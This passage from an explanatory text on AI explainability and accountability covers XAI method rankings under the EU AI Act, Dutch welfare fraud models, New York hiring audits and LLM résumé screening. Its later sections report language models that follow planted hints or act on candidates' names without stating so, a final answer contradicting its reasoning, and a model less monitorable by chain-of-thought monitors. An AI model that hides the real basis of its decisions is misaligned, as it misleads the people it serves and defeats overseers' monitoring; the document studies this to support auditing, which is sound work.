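Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to work out which methods suit which legal duties. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether an explanation names only inputs that really influenced the output and whether similar cases get similar explanations. They then decided which properties each part of the AI Act requires, gave less weight to those that are only preferable or partly required, and averaged the results. This table applies their formula to their ratings for Article 86:

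| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scored highest for the information that developers must give the organisations using a system (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76). Sovrano and colleagues warn that the scores do not prove compliance and are meaningful only relative to those of the other methods. The ratings are expert judgements. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers changed every draft. Moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter the ranking, but the researchers did not test the effect of errors in the ratings.

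The ranking helps in choosing between methods but doesn't show whether the best one is good enough. SHAP received full marks for leaving out nothing that matters, yet in the toy model it can give residence a share of zero even though approval required a longer residence. Because the ranking averages scores, a method's brevity can also offset its instability. Anchors ranks second despite the lowest possible rating for stability, which means it could give two nearly identical applicants different explanations. Sovrano and colleagues themselves consider stability mandatory under Article 86.

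### What a lender can and cannot comply with

Courts have decided very few of these questions, so the verdicts in this table are judgements based on the technical evidence. They assume that the lender uses a complex model and acts honestly.

| Duty | What the lender can supply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Principal reasons for a refusal (Regulation B) | Attributions against a fixed reference group | Can be met if the calculation is exact and blames only inputs the model uses; otherwise only in form |
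| Which data the lender used, and how different data would have changed the result (GDPR) | The applicant's file and tested counterfactuals | Can be met |
| The procedure and principles actually applied (GDPR), or the logic of the processing (Consumer Credit Directive) | Steps that people designed, plus an approximate account of the model | Can be met for the steps; only in form for the model's own reasoning |
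| The system's role in the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | A description of who or what decides at each stage | Can be met without any explanation method |
| The main elements of the decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Attributions or counterfactuals | Only in form, unless the lender also states where they hold |
| A real chance to contest the decision (GDPR) | Explanations alone | Cannot be met |
| Effective human oversight (AI Act) | Explanations alone | Cannot be met |
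| A legal justification, if Górski reads the law correctly | Output of explanation methods | Cannot be met |

The conclusion about the model's own reasoning is the most open to dispute. If later courts accept the CJEU's suggestion that a counterfactual might be enough, a lender could comply fully by running its model a few more times, and "principles" would mean only how the result responds to certain changes. If they take the word to mean the general rules by which the model weighs applicants, the lender would need an interpretable model like the one for pneumonia, because no current method can reliably extract such rules from a large neural network.

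The verdicts on contesting and oversight apply only to explanation methods used alone. A lender can make contesting possible by showing applicants their data, letting them test corrections and giving an employee the power to reverse a refusal. Oversight can work if staff can check a decision against something other than the model's output, such as bank statements or later repayment records.

The lender in the toy example could write the applicant a useful letter without LIME or SHAP. The letter would state the income and length of residence on file, how to correct them, and where to send other evidence that she can repay. It would also tell her that a higher income and a longer residence would have been enough together, but that neither would have been enough alone.

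## Welfare fraud models in Dutch cities and what auditors needed

An explanation of one refusal may help the borrower who receives it, but it does not show whether the lender's model makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. Finding that out requires testing the model on many people, and what testers can discover depends on what the organisation lets them see. Outsiders got different levels of access in three Dutch attempts to detect welfare fraud. The national government refused to show its system to a court. Rotterdam gave journalists its model but not the results of its investigations. Amsterdam shared its model and ran the journalists' tests on its results.

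Investigations are hard even on people who have done nothing wrong. Officials can demand bank statements or visit a home unannounced, and payments may arrive late. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the worst Dutch case, in which the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

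### A system the court could not check

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication) linked records from bodies such as the tax authority, municipalities and benefit agencies, and flagged people for fraud investigators. The law let it use 17 categories of data, including tax, housing and work records. A report flagging someone as a risk could stay on file for two years, and the government had no duty to tell them unless they asked. Civil rights groups sued the State, and The Hague District Court ruled in their favour in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020).

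The claimants said SyRI could learn its own patterns from data. The State said it only compared existing records using a simple decision tree, which gave points for each risk indicator and reported anyone whose total passed a cut-off. The judges could not tell who was right, because the State would not disclose the model or its indicators. They assumed from what ministers had told parliament that SyRI did not yet use deep learning, though the legislation allowed it. The State also said its inspectorate had validated the model, but gave the court no way to check this.

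The court struck down the SyRI legislation because people outside the government could not verify how the system worked. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some intrusion into private life, and it did not object to risk profiles as such. But without a way to check the system, someone named in a risk report could hardly defend herself against it, and nobody could rule out discrimination. The court thought the risk of discrimination was real because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Inspectorate staff checked for false hits before reporting anyone, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

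The judges ruled the legislation unlawful because there was no means of checking SyRI and no other safeguards made up for that. They did not find that SyRI was inaccurate or biased, and they had no evidence from which to calculate an error rate.

The State justified its secrecy by saying that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour. Cofone and Strandburg's distinction between gaming a system and becoming eligible is relevant here. One published example of a risk indicator was a bank account that the tax authority knew about but the welfare office did not. A claimant who learned of this check would probably declare the account, as the law already required. Another example was a person who rents several lock-up garages and registers many vehicles in a short time. That person could game the check by putting the vehicles in a relative's name. The risk of gaming may have justified hiding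 some indicators from the public, but it did not justify hiding them from a court.

### Rotterdam's model without its results

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year on average. The model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance.

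Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent nearly two years getting the material to test it. The city handed over the source code, a list of variables, its own performance evaluations and, eventually, the model file. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found that the city had mistakenly included the real training data, without names or postcodes, in the file behind the charts. They still did not have the labels showing which people had broken a rule.

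With the model file, they could run the kind of test that would have exposed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia network. They made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Nothing else differed between the copies, so any difference in the scores came from how the model used sex. They counted a person as flagged if their score would have been in the top tenth of the training data.

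| Comparison | What the journalists changed | Likelihood of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | Only the language variables | About 2.2 times as high |
| Women against men | Only sex | 1.25 times as high |
| People with money problems against others | Nothing | More than twice as high |
| Migrant mother against single Dutch man | All the facts in each profile | More than five times as high |

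By changing one fact at a time, the journalists could also see where a difference came from. Parents made up almost 1.7 times their normal share of the flagged group. When the journalists changed only whether each person had a child, the figure was 1.09, so most of the difference came from other facts associated with being a parent.

Age influenced the scores more than any other variable, and younger people got higher scores. But the model had learned to score people under 27 from only 52 examples in its training data, when a representative sample would have included about 880.

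The city's own evaluation found that the model was 50 percent better than choosing people at random. Random checks had found that about 21 percent of recipients had broken a rule, deliberately or not. If "50 percent better" means that the model's choices were one and a half times as likely to be right, only about a third of the people it picked had broken a rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a slight exaggeration, but she was right that the results were too poor to justify using the model.

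Without the labels, the journalists could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. If women broke the rules more often, that would partly explain a higher rate of flags. Even the labels would not have settled the question, because many came from anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. A fair test needed the results for people the city had investigated at random.

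Rotterdam already had code for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had not used that code. It stopped using the model in mid-2021, before the journalists obtained the model file. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. A story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes the decision to outside auditors, who found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data might produce biased results. Both sets of findings may have contributed. The city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had examined the city's algorithms that year, and its *Gekleurde technologie* notes that the city executive accepted all of the office's recommendations. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the audit showed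 that Rotterdam needed better records of how it checked variables for discrimination.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid these mistakes. The system screened new welfare applications and sent suspicious ones to investigators, a job caseworkers had done until then. It was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one for pneumonia, so staff could see how each fact changed the score. It used only 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out sex, nationality and age. A score above 0.56 led to an investigation.

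The city also decided in advance that Smart Check would count as a success if it led to fewer investigations, a larger share of them turned up real problems, and it was fairer than the caseworkers. The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. Its Participation Council, which included welfare recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Passing fairness tests would not have resolved that objection, because it applied even to a model that treated every group alike.

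To test for bias, the city ran the model on recent applications and had investigators check its choices, with no consequences for the applicants. There are several ways to compare the mistakes, and Lighthouse Reports calculated four of them for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
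| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications who were wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |

By the false discovery rate, the model was harder on Dutch citizens, and by the other measures it was harder on everyone else. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This still allows unequal treatment of people whose applications are sound. If *p* is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, then

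false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

The figures in the table imply that *p* was about 47 percent for Dutch citizens and 60 percent for non-Dutch citizens. If the city had reduced the false positive share for non-Dutch citizens to 13.7 percent, their false positive rate would still have been 34 percent, compared with 25.9 percent for Dutch citizens. A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in everything correctly would have been more likely to face an investigation than a Dutch applicant who had done the same. A model that makes mistakes can equalise both measures only if *p* is the same for both groups, so the city had to decide which kind of unfairness mattered more.

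The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. To correct this, the data scientists changed the weight of past applications in training. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to applications that had deserved investigation and more to those that had been sound. They did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap between the two groups, but it widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

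In 2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Distribution shift probably explains the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men. A gap at least that large would arise about one time in 13 even if the model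 treated both sexes alike. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the system was not discriminating. His team wanted another year or so to work on it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023.

Being able to read Smart Check did not help the city find the bias. Staff could see how much a second address raised a score, but the model contained no information about which groups tended to have several addresses or whose applications turned out to be sound. Journalists could test Rotterdam's model by switching a person's sex, which was one of its inputs, but Smart Check had no input for sex or nationality. The only way to find unequal errors was to compare its choices with the results of investigations for each group.

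The process was still unfair after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own tests had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". His criticism is fair, but it supports fixing the caseworkers' process rather than using a model that had done no better in the pilot.

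### What each level of access reveals

The Dutch cases suggest how much an auditor can learn from different kinds of material.

| What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A written description | The purpose, the legal basis and the kinds of data | Whether the description is true |
| Unlimited queries to the model | How the output changes when one input changes | Error rates, or bias through inputs nobody thought to test |
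| The code and model file | How the system calculates a score, and which checks the developers built | How often it is right, or whether staff ran the checks |
| Training data | Missing groups and unrepresentative examples | How well the system works in use |
| Results for whole groups | Error rates for those groups | Errors in groups nobody asked about, or in any one decision |
| Individual records with results | Error rates for any large enough group, and mistakes in individual cases | Bias in the investigators' own findings |

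Auditors can learn quite a lot by querying a model if its inputs include the characteristics that matter. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that changes an applicant's protected characteristics, and facts closely related to them, to those of the advantaged group, then checks whether the decision changes. This takes two queries per decision. In a test on census data that used high income as a proxy for a successful job application, reviewing 5 percent of the decisions, chosen with the tool, found 55 percent of the people the model had harmed. Choosing decisions by group membership instead found 6 percent.

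These results are less impressive than they look, because Barach counts people as harmed if that same change would reverse their rejection. The tool also misses any related fact the auditor has not listed, so an auditor of Smart Check would have had to guess which of its 15 inputs stood in for nationality.

Amsterdam could not legally give the journalists individual records, so it ran their tests itself and gave them totals for eight characteristics, such as sex and citizenship. The totals covered three datasets and the model before and after reweighting. Other cities could copy this arrangement, which protects applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the reweighted model might still discriminate against migrant women, for example. The journalists could not check this because the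 totals covered only one characteristic at a time.

### Records, independence and the power to act

Access is of little use unless the organisation has kept the right records. Suppose Smart Check had given an applicant a score of 0.58, and she objected six months later. To reconstruct the decision, someone would need the 15 facts as recorded when she was scored, the version of the model, the threshold and the investigator's notes. They could then add up the score again and find, for example, that an address she had never lived at had pushed it over the threshold of 0.56, a mistake they could not find if the log contained only the score.

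Auditors need a record of each version because organisations keep changing their systems. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and only 70 percent of the variables in the 2017–2018 version were still in the one that Lighthouse tested. Lighthouse's findings therefore don't show exactly how the city treated someone it flagged in 2018. Amsterdam kept better records but could not fully reproduce its own results. The Dutch government's algorithm register dates Amsterdam's pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse dates it to June to August. Sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. Unless they did, the city could not compare their mistakes directly with the model's.

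An auditor also needs a standard to judge the results against. Amsterdam's officials had said beforehand what the pilot should achieve, so they could see that it had failed. In the SyRI case, the claimants argued that the system had not worked, but the court held that the State did not have to establish its effectiveness in advance.

The auditor should not depend on the organisation that wants to use the system. A steering group advised on SyRI projects, but its members came from bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and the minister did not have to follow its advice. A national audit office is more independent. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021) published a framework for assessing an algorithm's governance, model and data, privacy, IT controls and ethics. The court also warned in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) that withdrawing an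 algorithm has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Finally, someone has to be responsible for acting on what the audit finds. Rotterdam had a bias test that nobody was obliged to run. In Amsterdam, an official who answered to the city council had the authority to stop the pilot and did so.

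### European duties and missing evidence

The EU's AI Act covers part of this list. It requires technical documentation, automatic logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, which would probably include a model that helps decide who receives welfare. The AI Omnibus postponed these duties, so they do not apply yet.

The judges in the SyRI case could have learned from documentation what kind of system SyRI was. Human oversight would have added less, since SyRI and Smart Check both had people checking the output. An investigator who reviews one application at a time may notice that a flagged application is sound, but she cannot see that the model wrongly flags women more often than men. To find that pattern, someone has to collect and compare the results of many investigations.

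How useful the logs are will depend on what they contain and who keeps them. Piernot and the lawyer Ana Jankov argue in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence it needs. A single decision may depend on a model from one company, software from another and business rules set by a third. Businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model's version or settings, the threshold or any later processing. A supplier may also update the model without the business recording the change.

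In such a case, a lender could be legally responsible for a refusal but unable to find out how it came about. A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, can decide what to record, while a city that buys a service has to secure access to the records in its contract before anyone challenges a decision.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 already requires private employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Employers that break the law face civil penalties.

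The audit has to report selection rates and impact ratios. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American discrimination law traditionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the ratio doesn't show whether the tool turned away qualified women, so a rejected candidate cannot use it to find out whether the tool treated her unfairly. Similarly, Lighthouse could not tell whether Rotterdam's model was wrong about the women it flagged.

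Enforcement has been a bigger problem. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined how the city enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that he found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the city's consumer and worker protection department handled complaints badly and reviewed compliance inaccurately. RiskTemplate's compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), says his staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one.

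The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants to these employers often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain. The city therefore has to look for undisclosed tools itself, for example by requiring employers to answer questions about their hiring software.

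The city's own systems have the same weakness. In August, City & State (2026) reported on another review by the state comptroller, which found that New York City relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of algorithmic tools, but that number doesn't include any tools the agencies failed to report.

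## Language models that state their reasons for a hiring decision

The audits that New York City requires measure how often a hiring tool selects people from each group, but they don't explain why a candidate was rejected. An employer that screens résumés with a large language model can get reasons by asking for them. In 2025, two researchers tested models on résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. Several leading models recommended candidates for interview at different rates depending on whether the name suggested a Black or white person, or a woman or a man, but the reasons they wrote never mentioned race or sex.

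### What written reasoning is

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from the instructions, the résumé and whatever it has already written. If the instructions ask it to reason before it answers, its reasoning becomes part of the input and can change the answer. Researchers call this reasoning text a chain of thought. Developers now also train "reasoning models", mostly by reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought before they answer.

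The model writes its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning can shape the answer, unlike post-hoc explanations such as those from LIME or SHAP. But the answer also depends directly on the résumé, and the model can leave out details that affected it. A candidate's name could affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. It could also affect the reasoning, for example by making the model write more about the candidate's weaknesses.

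A language model's stated reasons look to a regulator like the explanation the law requires. They are short, concern one person, and cite facts that the person can dispute, whereas a list of Shapley values means little to most applicants. The EU's AI Act lists hiring among its high-risk uses, so a rejected candidate may be able to ask for the main elements of the decision under Article 86. However, the standard the CJEU set in CK's case requires the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision.

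### Identical résumés with different names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates, using 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They made versions of each résumé that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, one of which explicitly ruled out both discriminating against historically disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

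Earlier studies had found that such warnings nearly eliminated bias, and the warnings did here too when the prompt contained little else. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed this gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10 percent.

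Across all the models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points, and they always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

Other studies suggest that the direction of the bias depends on the model and the country. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, audited 14 models and found that the direction had reversed between model generations. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested models on anonymised résumés in Singapore and found that they favoured résumés with signs that the candidate was a Chinese or Caucasian man. The models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke, and sex from hobbies and activities. Asking the models for explanations may have made the bias worse, so an employer can't rely on explanations to correct it.

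### Reasons that fit either decision

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for words related to race or sex and also had GPT-4o review them. They found no mention of race or sex in any setting where a model's decisions showed a significant gap. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write a long chain of thought before answering. In one setting, it recommended Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the name and pronouns did, and its reasoning never acknowledged them.

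One of these résumés came from an IT specialist with a military background and about 20 years of experience. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams and rejection when it was Todd Baker. Both times it mentioned the military background and wrote that the résumé could look more polished. It wrote that Williams's skills would transfer to a technology company, but that Baker's "outdated resume format" and lack of experience at such companies might keep him out of the top tier.

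A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so this pair doesn't prove that race or sex changed the decision. The evidence for bias is the gap across many résumés. But even if the two decisions differed by chance, the stated reasons don't explain the difference, since the same facts supported both decisions. A candidate in Baker's position might redesign his résumé in response to those reasons without improving his chances.

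### Correcting the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias inside the models. As a neural network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers ran models on short invented cases that differed in signs of race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gave them a direction associated with race or sex. They then adjusted the activations for every token of a new résumé:

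*v*′ = *v* − Σ<sub>d</sub> ( ⟨*v*, *u*<sub>d</sub>⟩ − *b*<sub>d</sub> ) *u*<sub>d</sub>

Here *v* is the original list of activations, *u*<sub>d</sub> is the direction for race or sex, and ⟨*v*, *u*<sub>d</sub>⟩ measures how far *v* lies along it. The midpoint between the two groups' averages along that direction is *b*<sub>d</sub>. If one group averages 5 along the race direction and the other averages 1, the midpoint is 3. Résumés at 4.6 and 0.8 both move to 3, while the parts of their activations unrelated to that direction stay the same.

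This usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the résumé had no name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college. The result is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and sex had contributed to the gaps. However, Karvonen and Marks tested the correction only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, not on the commercial models whose stated reasons they had searched, so they did not show directly that the same representations affected the commercial models' decisions.

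The correction can have side effects. Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, though two other models lost less than half a point. With the realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B also accepted 67 percent of candidates, up from 53.5 percent. Equal treatment alone can't explain the increase, because even the favoured group's acceptance rate had been about 60 percent at most. An employer that used the correction would have to check whom the model was now accepting and why.

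### Hints planted in the question

Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by adding an influence themselves. In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model chooses C without the hint and A with it, the hint probably caused the switch.

The team corrected for switches that happen by chance. If a model switches to the hinted option 30 times and to each of the two remaining options 3 times, about 3 of the 30 switches were probably due to chance. For the switches to the hinted option, the team checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it.

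*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 39 percent. Reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint than when it acknowledged it, so longer reasoning is not a sign of honesty.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and the type of hint also made a large difference:

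| Hint | Share of switches in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. When Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, the result was 69.7 percent. A second method, which looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests this may be because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed.

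Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user reads. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5 percent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. A rejected candidate would normally see at most the final answer.

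In an example published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a model's final answer contradicted its chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1 was asked to choose the next step for a mentally competent patient who refused insulin. The question included computer code that revealed the expected answer, which was to have a court appoint a guardian. The chain of thought discussed the code at length and concluded that doctors should respect her refusal. The final answer recommended the guardian, with a confident argument about safeguards and no mention of the code.

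### Whether newer models are more faithful

Anthropic wrote in its reports on later Claude models that the models rarely followed such hints, which made the test uninformative. Redwood Research repeated the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and found that every one still followed some hints. GPT-5 was fairly good at acknowledging them. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most models did and rarely acknowledged them.

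All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. Tests that use only wrong hints, like Young's, may therefore make models look more faithful than they are.

Redwood's results are somewhat uncertain. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the person who supervised it was about 85 percent confident in the basic conclusions. The newest commercial models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out a hint that the full text mentioned.

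The hint tests show no general improvement. In Young's test, newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. DeepSeek's scores rose from 74.8 to 89.9 percent, and those of Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 56.3 to 68.3 percent. But OpenAI's models seem to have got worse between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, which are closer to real decisions than exam questions with hints. They had a language model suggest factors that might matter and write pairs of applications that differed in one of them. If a factor changed a model's decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30 percent of the changed cases, they counted the factor as an unstated bias.

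On résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, five of the seven models favoured women without saying so, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. The effects were about 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the earlier study. About a third of the effects across the three tasks had confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real.

The method also found influences that few auditors would have thought to test. One model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job didn't require it, and two favoured formally written loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and an acceptable risk for the other.

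Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about race and sex far more than the other models. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5 percent of its responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But in loan decisions it sometimes described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". This wording doesn't show whether the details were in fact irrelevant, and Arcuschin and colleagues count it as a mention either way.

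AI developers also want to know how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, which they call monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better at controlling its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### The case for stated reasons

Written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too hard to do without it. A model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, so for a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. If it makes a mistake in one of those steps, a reader has a good chance of finding it.

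Even then, the reasoning may leave out something important. A chain of thought can't reflect every detail of a model's computation, so *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tests only whether it reveals the key factors. The paper reports cases where it did not, on tasks where the model needed the written steps to reach its answer. Screening a résumé is usually much easier than such tasks. The models in the hiring study could answer yes or no without writing any reasoning, and Karvonen and Marks suggest that this makes it easy for a model to produce a plausible rationalisation.

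People's own reports are incomplete too, as the experiment with switched photographs of faces showed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an American study in which employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50 percent more often than applicants with the same résumé and Black-sounding names. Few of those employers would have given the name as their reason, so a model that leaves race out of its stated reasons may be no less honest than a human recruiter.

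A language model is much easier to test than a human recruiter. An auditor can submit the same résumé to a model a thousand times under different names, while a recruiter would soon notice the repetition. Testing is also more urgent for a model because many employers may use the same one, and its biases would then affect a candidate's applications to all of them.

Having a recruiter review the model's recommendations may not help much. *Linguistic Triggers* also describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with racially biased advice from a simulated AI. They followed the advice up to 90 percent of the time.

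### An explanation, or evidence for an auditor

A model's stated reasons should not serve as the explanation of a hiring decision. The law generally requires the actual basis for the decision, and the stated reasons may omit it, as they did in the résumé studies. Candidates can't detect the omission because they see only their own applications.

The model's stated reasons can still help a candidate correct factual mistakes. If the model writes that he has no experience with cloud software, he can point to the job where he used it. An employer could also have a recruiter decide before she sees the model's recommendation, as a judge could with a COMPAS score. The recruiter would then give the candidate her own reasons.

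A model's stated reasons are useful evidence to an auditor when they contain something incriminating. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that a chain of thought can help a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. If a model writes that a candidate's name suggests an ethnic minority and that hiring her would add diversity, the auditor knows what to test. But the auditor learns almost nothing about whether race mattered if the reasons never mention it. The auditor should ask for the full chain of thought where possible, since final answers and summaries may leave out more.

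To find out whether race mattered, she has to change the names and compare the decisions, using the employer's exact prompt. Karvonen and Marks found that one additional instruction could bring back a gap that had disappeared, so a test with a simplified prompt could miss the bias. She also needs many résumés. If changing the name reverses 15 percent of decisions, 10 percent in one direction and 5 percent in the other, she would need about 470 pairs of résumés for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

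New York's audits could miss such a gap. If a model recommended 45 percent of one group and 39 percent of another, the impact ratio would be 0.87, above the traditional warning level of 0.8. In a test with matched résumés, a consistent 6-point gap would have to come from the names, because the qualifications are identical.

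## An experiment in finding a language model's hidden aim

An auditor who suspects that a hiring model responds to candidates' names can change the names and compare the decisions. That test doesn't help find an influence nobody suspects. For instance, a language model might have learned to write whatever its developers' scoring program rates highly, which usually looks like being helpful. Researchers call this a hidden objective, or hidden aim. "Aim" here means only that the model's outputs tend towards one result across many situations.

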